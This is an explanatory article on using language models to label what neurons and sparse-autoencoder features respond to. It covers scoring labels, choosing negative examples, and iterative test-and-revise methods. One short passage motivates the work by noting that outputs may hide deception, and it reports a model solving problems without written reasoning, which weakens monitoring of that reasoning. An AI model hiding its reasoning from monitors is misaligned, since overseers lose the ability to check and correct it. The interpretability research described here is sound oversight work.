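# Using Language Models to Label the Concepts Behind Neuron Activations

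## Neurons, activating examples and the labelling task

Neuron labelling means attaching a short description, such as "crosswalk" or "legal clauses", to a single unit in a neural network so that a person can tell what the unit responds to. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work. Researchers used to write these labels by hand or pick them from a fixed list of words. Since 2023 they have increasingly used a large language model, which reads examples that activate the unit, often alongside examples that do not, and proposes what the activating ones have in common.

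### Neurons, layers and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes a new list and passes it on. A neuron computes one number in the new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

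When an image network processes a photograph, a neuron near the output gives one number for the whole picture, while neurons in the earlier, convolutional layers give a grid of numbers, one for each region. The early layers respond mostly to colours, lines and textures and the later ones to objects, so a label made of ordinary nouns is more likely to fit a neuron near the end of the network. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron gives a number for every token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired whenever its activation is positive.

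Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and partly for that reason many researchers label SAE features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of the layer's activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular mix of neurons), and each f is the amount of that direction present in x. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so most of the amounts are zero for any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a dictionary of 4,096 features for a 512-neuron layer of a small language model.

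An SAE feature gives one number per token, just as a neuron does, so the same labelling methods work on both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) accordingly defines a unit as any function that turns an input into a single number. The preference for features over neurons has weakened recently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing what a language model computes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

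Labels could help reveal problems that a model's outputs don't show. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 paper that started the current wave of work, notes that it might be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. The worry has grown since. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning reveals less. Labels also have direct uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually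 did better still. Labelling all of a model's neurons by hand is impractical, since even GPT-2 XL, a tiny model by present standards, has 307,200 of them.

### Positives, negatives and a description

The labelling task starts with two sets of inputs. The positives, P, activate the neuron strongly, and the negatives, N, activate it weakly or not at all. The task is to find a description E that is true of every input in P and false of every input in N.

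This formulation comes from concept induction, a technique from formal logic that Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied to neurons in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. In their version, E is a logical expression over named classes, such as "road and car", and truth is defined by a knowledge base K. "This image falls under E" must follow from K for every positive and for no negative. If no expression separates the two sets perfectly, the software returns scored approximations. A language model used as the explainer (the model that proposes the label) relies on what it learned in training instead of K, and whether a label is true of an example becomes a matter of judgement. For instance, a photograph that shows a crossing sign and a lot of sky may or may not count as a picture of a crosswalk.

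Activations are continuous, so dividing images into positive and negative examples requires thresholds. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 photographs through a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined the 64 neurons of a late layer. For each neuron, they used photographs that reached at least 80% of its highest activation across the set as positives, and those at 20% or below as negatives. One neuron had a maximum of 10.90, so its thresholds were 8.72 and 2.18. From the resulting positives and negatives, concept induction produced the label "cross_walk".

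The choice of cut-offs can change the label a neuron receives. Photographs with activations between 2.18 and 8.72 are excluded, so the label has to account only for the clear cases. The cut-offs also depend on the maximum activation, which comes from a single photograph. If one odd photograph had produced an activation of 21.80, the upper cut-off would have risen to 17.44 and that photograph would have been the only positive. Other researchers use different cut-offs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), for example, counts any activation above zero as positive.

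Even with P and N fixed, many descriptions may fit. If the positives are all photographs of city streets and the negatives are kitchens and bedrooms, then "crosswalk", "road" and "traffic light" might separate the two sets about equally well. A list of the positives ("photograph 12 or photograph 40 or …") would separate them perfectly without explaining anything.

### Scoring a label

A label E can be scored as a prediction that the neuron will activate strongly wherever E is true. Suppose a label is true of 9 out of 10 positives and 6 out of 40 negatives. It is then right about 9 positives and 34 negatives. The table compares it with two useless labels, one true of no examples and one true of all of them.

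| Measure | Definition | Label true of 9 positives and 6 negatives | Label true of nothing | Label true of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all examples that the label sorts correctly | 43/50 = 0.86 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| Recall | Share of the positives that the label is true of | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | Of the examples the label is true of, the share that are positives | 9/15 = 0.60 | undefined | 10/50 = 0.20 |
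| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of negatives that the label is false of | (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some papers treat the neuron as the prediction and the concept as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this swaps recall and precision. A figure for either is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the paper uses.

Coverage is the concept-induction term for accuracy. In the table, a label true of nothing scores within 0.06 of a fairly good one because most of the examples are negatives. With 990 negatives instead of 40, the empty label would score 0.99. Dalal and colleagues reported a coverage of 0.994 for "cross_walk", but coverage exceeded 0.96 for every neuron that activated at all, so this score is less conclusive than it sounds. They would have rejected labels with low coverage, but found none.

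Recall alone can't show that a label is too broad, and precision alone can't show that it is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that activates only for the pets. The label "animal" is too broad, with a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, while "pet" scores 1 on both.

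Balanced accuracy exposes the empty label, but it can be high for a label that would be nearly useless for finding the neuron's inputs in ordinary data. The label in the worked example is wrongly true of 15% of the negatives. Suppose that in ordinary data only one input in a thousand activates the neuron strongly, and that the label keeps the same error rates. Among a thousand inputs, it would be true of about 150 that don't activate the neuron strongly and roughly one that does. Precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.006, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.875. Precision therefore depends heavily on how many negatives the researcher includes in the test.

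### Three questions about a label

Whether the label fits the examples shown is the easiest thing to measure, because P and N are already available, but it is also the least informative, because the explainer chose the label to fit them. In the study by Dalal and colleagues, the label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, yet fewer than 4% of newly collected images for those words strongly activated the neuron.

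That failure concerns a separate question, whether the label predicts new examples. With an accurate label, a reader can predict which inputs will activate the neuron, including inputs that the explainer never saw. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a label should not be tested on the data used to produce it, for the same reason that an exam should not reuse the worked examples from class. New data can still be too easy. If the negative test examples are all photographs of bedrooms, for instance, the labels "crosswalk" and "road" will score the same.

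A neuron's activation feeds into later layers and may change the model's output, but a label for the inputs that activate the neuron need not describe how. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based descriptions, which cover the inputs that activate a unit, from output-based descriptions, which cover how the unit's activation changes the network's output. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. For example, a neuron could activate only on mentions of years and still have no effect on how the model answers questions about years. Testing for an effect requires changing the activation and checking whether the answers change.

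*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The neuron pushes the output towards the word "John", both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Such a description could be correct about the inputs and still miss what the two cases have in common. A faithful label describes what the neuron represents or does. Bricken and colleagues set a demanding standard for their features. The conditions that activate a feature should make sense across varied data, and the feature's downstream effects should be consistent with that interpretation.

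### Labels from fixed lists

Before language models wrote labels, most automated methods matched neurons to concepts from a list prepared beforehand. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which human annotators had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the regions with the top 0.5% of activations with the regions marked for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. The best match became the label if the result exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units passed even this low threshold in the network rated most interpretable. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit tracking a concept missing from the list would score badly, however clear the concept was. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022)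 removed the need for annotated images. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score 20,000 common English words against each image, and gave each neuron the word whose scores best matched its pattern of activations. The concept induction of Dalal and colleagues used about 2 million classes from Wikipedia and could combine them, but it again required images with annotated objects.

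A longer list helps only if it contains the right concept. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) tried doing without a list in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They gave GPT-4 the object tags of each neuron's positives and of a reduced set of negatives, and asked which classes of object or general scenario were present in the positives but not in the negatives.

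## Prompting a language model to name the shared concept

One-pass methods take a neuron's label from a single reply, as when GPT-4 reads the object tags of the neuron's positive and negative examples and names the difference. These methods are the cheapest way to label large numbers of neurons. They all follow the same five steps: run many inputs through the subject model and record the neuron's activations, choose some examples, convert them into a form the explainer can read, prompt the explainer, and take the label from its reply. The methods differ mostly in which examples they choose and in what form they give them to the explainer, and either choice can change the label.

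### From activations to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) labelled SAE features of two open language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the subject model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. A feature that never activates on this text has no positive examples, so it can't be labelled. This happened to 15% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionaries, which have 131,000 features per layer. Most of these features were not dead, since only 1% stayed inactive on text closer to the dictionaries' training data.

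For each remaining feature, Paulo and colleagues chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. They put double angle brackets around the activating tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the excerpt. They instructed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to describe the pattern briefly, ignore uninformative examples and avoid listing alternatives. The prompt also contained worked examples, one of which paired excerpts containing phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" with the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The last line of the reply had to be the label, so that a program could extract it. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

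These settings have drawbacks. A feature that depends on something 100 tokens earlier will look arbitrary in a 32-token excerpt, and Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to label such features badly. The ban on alternatives keeps labels tidy but also pushes the explainer to cover two unrelated triggers with one phrase.

The choice of positives also affects the label. Many methods use only the inputs with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activations. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, while the wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scorer using these labels to decide which excerpts activated the feature was right 74% of the time with the first and 93% with the second. But for another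 feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that was 54% accurate, barely above chance. On average, the wider sample gave more accurate labels. Dalal and colleagues at Kansas State required positives to reach 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is much closer to the top-only approach, so their labels may fit only the strongest activations.

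Some researchers narrow the positives further. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) started with the 50 images that activated a neuron most and used CLIP, an image–text model, to select the 36 most alike. They did this because their explainer, GPT-4V, tended to refuse to answer when the images had no obvious concept in common. The filter makes a clear answer more likely, but if the 14 discarded images show a second concept, the label will omit it.

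### What the explainer sees

The explainer can name only what its input format preserves, and object tags preserve the least. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kansas State prompt in more detail. The tags name the objects that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The prompt included all the positives but had room for only one negative per type of scene. GPT-4 gave its three best answers, and the researchers kept one of them as the label. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that the answers would be nearly repeatable.

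GPT-4 saw only lists of object tags, not the photographs. Tags can be enough to identify a scene. For example, a list with stands, tomatoes, shopping carts and a weighing machine suggests some kind of food shop. But the tags don't record colour, lighting, texture, viewpoint or how the objects are arranged, so a neuron that responds to red things, or to rooms seen from a doorway, will get a label based on whatever objects happen to accompany them. The method also needs annotated images, a drawback Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. On new images, the labels from this prompt did somewhat worse than those from concept induction.

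An explainer that reads images can name anything visible. Hoang and colleagues shrank their 36 images and arranged them in a grid as one picture. GPT-4V could accept several images, but using one cut costs and let the method work with models that accept only a single image. The resulting labels were often more specific than those of MILAN, an earlier system trained on images that people had described. MILAN labelled 168 of 512 neurons in a CLIP network "text". For many of these, GPT-4V named the particular word or the kind of text, such as text from video games. It also gave uninformative answers, such as "a variety of objects in different settings". Hoang and colleagues added these answers to the prompt as examples of what not to write, which made them less common but did not eliminate them.

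A grid of small pictures loses fine detail and doesn't show which part of each picture activated the neuron. If every positive shows a dog on a lawn, the explainer has to guess whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features of models that take both images and text. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to five strongly activating image–question pairs per feature. In one version of the prompt, they laid heat maps over the images to show which regions received the most weight from the attention heads that contributed most to the feature. In early results, the heat maps typically raised a label's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, by about 0.2. That would be a large gain, but Batra and colleagues treat automatic labelling as a side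 check and report it only briefly.

Each token in a text has its own activation value, so the researcher can show the model exactly where the neuron activates. When OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, it gave GPT-4 text excerpts together with the neuron's activation on each token. Paulo and colleagues instead put brackets around the active tokens, a format they call more natural because the sentence stays readable. They also tested whether the explainer needs the activation strengths once the tokens are marked, and found that including them made little difference. They scored the labels in three ways. The median score was 0.76 with the strengths and 0.75 without them on the first, 0.74 and 0.73 on the second, and 0.68 either way on the third. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51.

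All of these formats leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or help the model count sentences. The marked excerpts would look the same in both cases.

### Choosing the negatives

Paulo, Hoang, Batra and their respective colleagues all put only positives in the labelling prompt and used negatives only to test the finished label. If the prompt includes both, the language model has to describe how the two sets differ. This task predates its use on neurons. In 2022 and 2023, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues used language models to describe how two sets of texts differ. If one set activates a neuron and the other doesn't, the description can serve as the neuron's label. In 2023, Singh and colleagues published SASC, a method for labelling any component that turns text into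 a number. It tests a label by having a language model write texts that match it.

In vision, a 2023 method called FALCON collected words for images that strongly activated a neuron and for similar images that activated it weakly. It then deleted from the first list every word that was also in the second. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that this is brittle, because it completely removes words that are only partly relevant. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's own standard for being explainable.

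An invented example shows how much depends on which negatives the researcher picks. Suppose a neuron responds to open umbrellas, and its positives are four photographs of people under umbrellas on rainy city streets. Five labels are true of all four. The negatives could be:

- random photographs: a kitchen, a bowl of fruit and a woman at a desk
- photographs with low activations, one per type of scene: a kitchen, a man in an office, a beach and shoppers on a dry street
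- near misses: people in raincoats on a wet street, and a man standing in the rain with a folded umbrella

| Label | No negatives | Random | Low activation, one per scene | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | survives | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| City street | survives | survives | ruled out | ruled out |
| Rain | survives | survives | survives | ruled out |
| Umbrella | survives | survives | survives | ruled out |
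| Open umbrella | survives | survives | survives | survives |

Without negatives, the explainer has to guess which shared feature to name, and "people walking in the rain" would be a reasonable answer. Only the near misses single out the right label. The input format also matters, because an explainer that reads annotators' tags can't tell the positives from the second near miss if open and folded umbrellas are both tagged "umbrella".

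Random negatives rarely rule out a wrong label, because most wrong labels are false of most random inputs. If a wrong label is true of a share q of the non-activating inputs, it survives m random negatives with probability (1 − q)^m. For example, if 1% of non-activating photographs show rain, the wrong label "rain" survives nine random negatives with probability 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 300 negatives. If half of the near misses show rain, nine near misses reduce the probability to 0.002, and nine images fit in a prompt much more easily than 300.

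The problem is worse for SAE features in language models, most of which are active in less than 0.1% of the text. Paulo and colleagues note that random non-activating excerpts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because the word is unlikely to occur in them. For example, if a feature is active on "bank" only in financial news, an excerpt about a river bank would help show this. They suggest looking for such counterexamples among the excerpts that activate a similar feature.

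A random draw of negatives may include inputs that activate the neuron, and these would count against the correct label. Choosing negatives by low activation excludes them. For a sparse feature, a random draw rarely includes such inputs, so the two methods give almost the same negatives. For a neuron that activates on half of all photographs, it would include them constantly, so a cut-off such as the Kansas State group's 20% of the maximum is necessary. However, the cut-off does not make the negatives resemble the positives. If one negative is drawn from each of ten types of scene, most negatives for a neuron that responds to something in streets will show places such as bathrooms, kitchens and offices, and almost any label about streets would pass.

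In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied when features for school subjects appear during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. They describe a contrastive labelling procedure in which a language model reads equal numbers of texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and has to name a concept found only in the activating texts. But in their own experiments, they labelled each feature from its ten strongest examples alone. They used non-activating texts only to check the labels against activating ones, using five of each. Their results therefore can't show whether the contrastive instruction works.

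Some of the labels that passed their check are very broad, such as "Human-related Processes" and "Natural Phenomena and Processes". Each had an F1 score of 0.91. With ten examples, that score means the label fitted all five texts that activated the feature and one of the five that did not. The texts were exam questions from dozens of subjects, so most of the non-activating ones were probably about unrelated subjects. Another biology question that did not activate the feature would have been a harder test for either label.

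Near misses can come from the dataset or from the proposed label. In the dataset, the researcher looks for the most similar input to each positive among those that don't activate the neuron. To get near misses from the label, Hoang and colleagues used sibling concepts, which fall under the same broader category, as golden retriever and Pembroke corgi both fall under dog. If the neuron responds to golden retrievers and the proposed label is "Pembroke", photographs of other dog breeds can expose the mistake, but photographs of cats and horses can't, because the neuron would stay silent under either label. Siblings require a proposed label, so Hoang and colleagues used them to check labels after the prompt. They had a language model name the broader category and five siblings, and an image generator draw the siblings. The language model sometimes chose too broad a category, such as cars for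 "red sedans", or a sibling that overlapped with the concept, such as rectangles for "lines".

Their own labels show that a prompt without negatives can produce a label that is too general. In the final layer of an image classifier, the units for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead were all labeled "sharks", which is true of every positive example for all three units. Showing the explainer hammerheads as negatives for the tiger shark unit would at least have given it a reason to be more specific.

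### Testing prompts with near misses

Bouanani and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether negatives improve the labels a model proposes. They took the nine images that activated a unit most and paired each with a near miss from the same dataset. If x⁺ is a positive, a(x) the unit's activation on image x, and μ its average activation, the near miss is

x⁻ = the image x with the largest ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x)⟩, among those with a(x) < μ

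Here φ(x) is CLIP's representation of an image, a list of numbers scaled to length one. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which measures similarity. The near miss is the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average.

The explainers were six versions, with 8 to 38 billion parameters, of InternVL, an open model that reads images and text. One prompt contained a grid of the nine positives and asked for three concepts that all of them shared. The other added a grid of the nine near misses and asked for three concepts present in all the positives and absent from the near misses. Both limited each concept to four words. Bouanani and colleagues applied the prompts to the 200 SAE features of a CLIP image network with the highest average activation in a collection of everyday photographs.

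Adding near misses to the prompt made the labels more varied. Each explainer's 600 labels included an average of 529 different ones, compared with 390 from positives alone. The labels also grew slightly longer, from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. For one feature, the positives showed women in many settings and the near misses mostly showed men. The explainers wrote labels about human activities when given only the positives, and labels about women when also given the near misses.

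Longer and more varied labels need not be more accurate, so the researchers also checked them against images the explainer had not seen. They used SigLIP, another image–text model, to estimate how well each label fitted each image, and correlated the estimates with the feature's activations. The correlation rose significantly for five of the six explainers, and by more than 18% for the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3. This is fair evidence that near misses help, and perhaps that stronger explainers make better use of them. The experiment had no prompt with random negatives, so it does not show whether near misses work better than those. The contrastive prompt also contained 18 images instead of nine, so some of the benefit could in principle come from the extra images.

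### Using near misses to select a label

The explainer's proposals can also go into a larger pool of candidates, from which a second step picks the final label. Contrastive Semantic Projection, the method that gives the paper by Bouanani and colleagues its name, uses near misses in this second step. It subtracts from each positive the part that it shares with its near miss:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

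The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The method averages v over the pairs, giving more weight to positives with higher activations, and chooses the candidate whose CLIP representation is most similar to this average.

A small calculation shows why this can change the label. Suppose a unit responds to cartons, but its positives all show cats sitting in cartons. Let c and f be CLIP's directions for "carton" and "cat", and assume for simplicity that they are perpendicular unit vectors. If the cat is more prominent, a positive might be 0.6c + 0.8f. Its near miss, a cat without a carton, is f. With γ = 0 the positive is unchanged, and "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5 the result is 0.6c + 0.4f, so "carton" scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. With γ = 1 only the carton component, 0.6c, remains.

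In real representations the two directions overlap. If the overlap ⟨c, f⟩ is positive, the subtraction also removes some of the carton concept, and a larger γ removes more. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and its near misses were other animals in similar landscapes. Full subtraction removed most of the animal content from the positives, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

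Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on 200 units in each of two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP network. They started the pool of candidate labels with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a large image dataset, then added labels that InternVL3 14B had generated from positives only, or from positives and near misses. To score a final label, they used an image generator to make pictures of it and measured the unit's average activation on those pictures as a percentage of its maximum on real images. The table gives the averages with full subtraction.

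| Units | Class names only | Plus labels from positives | Plus labels from positives and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| SAE features, Top-K version | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| SAE features, standard version | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Having a model propose labels raised scores by more than 4 points in the two classifiers. Adding near misses to the prompt raised scores by about 2 more points in two of the four cases and by almost nothing in the others. Across all units, this extra gain was statistically significant but small. It also depended on how the researchers selected the final label. With one rival selection method, the score for ResNet-101 fell from 38.5 to 36.9 when the proposals came from the contrastive prompt.

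Near misses made a larger difference in the selection step. For ResNet-50, with only the class names as candidates, the score rose steadily from 28.2 with γ = 0 to 34.4 with γ = 1. The simpler method of subtracting the average near miss from the average positive reached only 28.4. For the Top-K features, the score rose from 50.4 to a peak of 58.4 at γ = 0.9, then dropped slightly. One of these features had positives that almost all showed spiders in webs. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but images drawn from those labels activated the feature weakly. The near misses contained spiders and insects but no webs, and the projection led to the label "spider web", whose images activated the feature strongly.

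A rival method that fits the whole range of activations did best for all four groups of units on another measure, the correlation between SigLIP's estimates and the activations on held-out images. Near misses seem to help more with finding a label that activates the unit strongly than with predicting its weaker activations. This fits the design of the near-miss method, which builds its summary of a unit from the 30 images with the highest activations.

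Near misses mattered more in a medical case. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features of a model for skin lesions, using about 25,000 close-up photographs. The InternVL models gave generic, non-medical labels, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode as the explainer. The starting pool had only eight diagnoses. The measure was again the correlation with held-out activations, but a dermatology model made the estimates. Averaged over the selection methods, adding labels proposed from positives improved the correlation by 12.7%, while adding labels proposed with near misses improved it by 35.4%. All five selection methods did better with the near-miss labels than with the labels from positives, although one barely changed. The individual comparisons are noisy because there are only 64 features. For example, the best method went from 21.6% to 25.3%, with a standard error of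 about 2.3 points on each figure.

The positives for one of the skin features were all taken with the same close-up imaging technique, and several methods labeled the feature with that technique. The near misses were close-ups of the same kind, so the projection instead selected "longitudinal nail streaks". But full subtraction often made the results worse on the skin photographs. The average similarity between positives and near misses was 0.96 out of 1, so removing what they shared removed most of the useful signal. With only the diagnoses as candidates, the correlation was 12.2% with full subtraction, compared with 18.2% with γ = 0.1. The best value of γ was around 0.5, compared with 0.9 or 1 for ordinary photographs, and there is no rule yet for choosing it in advance.

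Near misses can also mislead an explainer that follows its instructions perfectly. Suppose the umbrella neuron needs both a person and an open umbrella, and every near miss shows an open umbrella on an empty pavement. "Person" is then true of all the positives and false of all the negatives, although a photograph of a person alone would not activate the neuron. Bouanani and colleagues describe the same risk for a unit that responds to cats in cartons, if its near misses systematically lack one of the two. Using some near misses without the person and some without the umbrella would rule out the mistake, but the dataset has to contain them. The search for near misses also depends on CLIP. If CLIP represents two images as nearly the same when they differ in an important way, the researcher may mistake a poor comparison for a close one.

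## Methods that test and revise a label before accepting it

A one-pass label has to fit only the examples in the prompt, and a wrong label can fit them by accident. One SAE feature in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, responds to the ending of "can't". Its one-pass label, English negative contractions using "n't", was too broad. Every text with "can't" also contains a negative contraction, so the examples that activated the feature could not expose the mistake. Similar texts with "won't" that did not activate the feature would have helped, if the dataset had any and the search had found them. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write new sentences that the label should cover. The sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation.

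A few tests like this can reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose only a quarter of the new inputs written to fit a label activate the neuron. The chance that three in a row all activate it is 0.25³, or about 0.016. Iterative methods repeat the test many times. The explainer proposes a label, a generator writes inputs to match, a program measures the neuron's activations on them, and the explainer uses the results to keep, reword or replace the label.

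Shaham and colleagues published an early version, MAIA, in 2024. It has a vision-language model design its own experiments, using tools for finding images that strongly activate a neuron and for generating and editing new ones.

### Testing concepts with generated images

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Their method, also called LINE, keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each neuron:

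1. A program measures the neuron's activation on 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five best class names and five random ones go on the scoreboard.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads the concepts with their scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. The program runs the pictures through the subject model. The average of the neuron's five activations is the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.
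5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes one general term for the top three concepts, and the program scores that too. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

The program also rescores the ten starting concepts on generated pictures so that all the scores are comparable. The language model receives no images. High-scoring and low-scoring concepts serve the same purpose as positive and negative examples in a one-pass prompt.

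For one neuron in a network that classifies scenes, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model first proposed "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard, and then "flat surface", which scored 0.11. Its third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46. No proposal in the next seven rounds scored close to that, and two repeated concepts from the starting list. The general term at the end, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

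Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled 100 neurons in each of six image networks and scored the labels with CoSy, a benchmark that also generates pictures of each label. The main score is the probability that such a picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, which picks from a list of common words, and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model describes parts of the activating images and another summarises the descriptions. LINE's winning label came from the language model's proposals for only about a quarter of the neurons, and from the starting list for the others.

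Each neuron took six to nine minutes and required eleven calls to the language model and up to 105 generated pictures. In the runs for which Zaigrajew and colleagues gave a breakdown of the time, generating the pictures took 88% of it.

Another check used an image editor to remove the labelled object from real photographs while leaving the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activations of the neurons with those labels almost to zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person still had to inspect the results.

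### Writing text to test rival labels

SAGE works on SAE features of language models and tests several hypotheses side by side. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which concerns what should not activate it. For each one, GPT-5 writes a test text, a program measures the feature's activation on it, and GPT-5 chooses among four outcomes:

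- accept the hypothesis, if the activation is as strong as predicted
- reject it, if repeated tests fail
- refine it, if the result fits in part, and test the new wording
- "refute" it, which despite the name means keeping the hypothesis for now and writing a different text to find out why the prediction failed

When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence and can ask for more tests before it writes the final label. For a feature about locks in multithreaded code, one test sentence was "He turned the lock on the door." The feature's activation stayed at its baseline, and the final label excludes everyday uses of the word.

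Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. The baseline was the one-pass method of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, also with GPT-5 as the explainer. They used two measures:

- Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences written from the label that reach half the feature's highest activation in the original excerpts. It rose from 0.30 to 0.59 on average.
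- Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the activations a language model predicts from the label and the real ones on held-out text. It rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

This comparison is fairly clean because both sides use the same explainer, though ten features per layer is a small sample. The process used a lot of tokens, about 26,500 per turn when it started from ten hypotheses. Starting from fifteen used 19% more tokens and raised predictive accuracy by only 0.003.

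*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) puts more weight on texts that should not activate the feature. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the label to pick out activating texts and how much the activations differ between the two sets. The measures on which a label scores worst guide the next revision. For instance, if a model can't pick out the activating texts, the label may be too broad.

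One feature was first labeled as knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but texts written from that label activated it no more than the controls did. When the agent revised the label to informal French in discussions of technology, the two sets differed by 2.5 standard deviations, so the French clearly mattered. But the measurements were noisy, since two revisions with almost the same meaning got opposite results. "French colloquial expressions and syntax patterns" in informal talk about technology separated the sets by 2.2 standard deviations in the right direction, while "informal French syntax and colloquial phrases" on the same subject separated them by 0.7 in the wrong direction.

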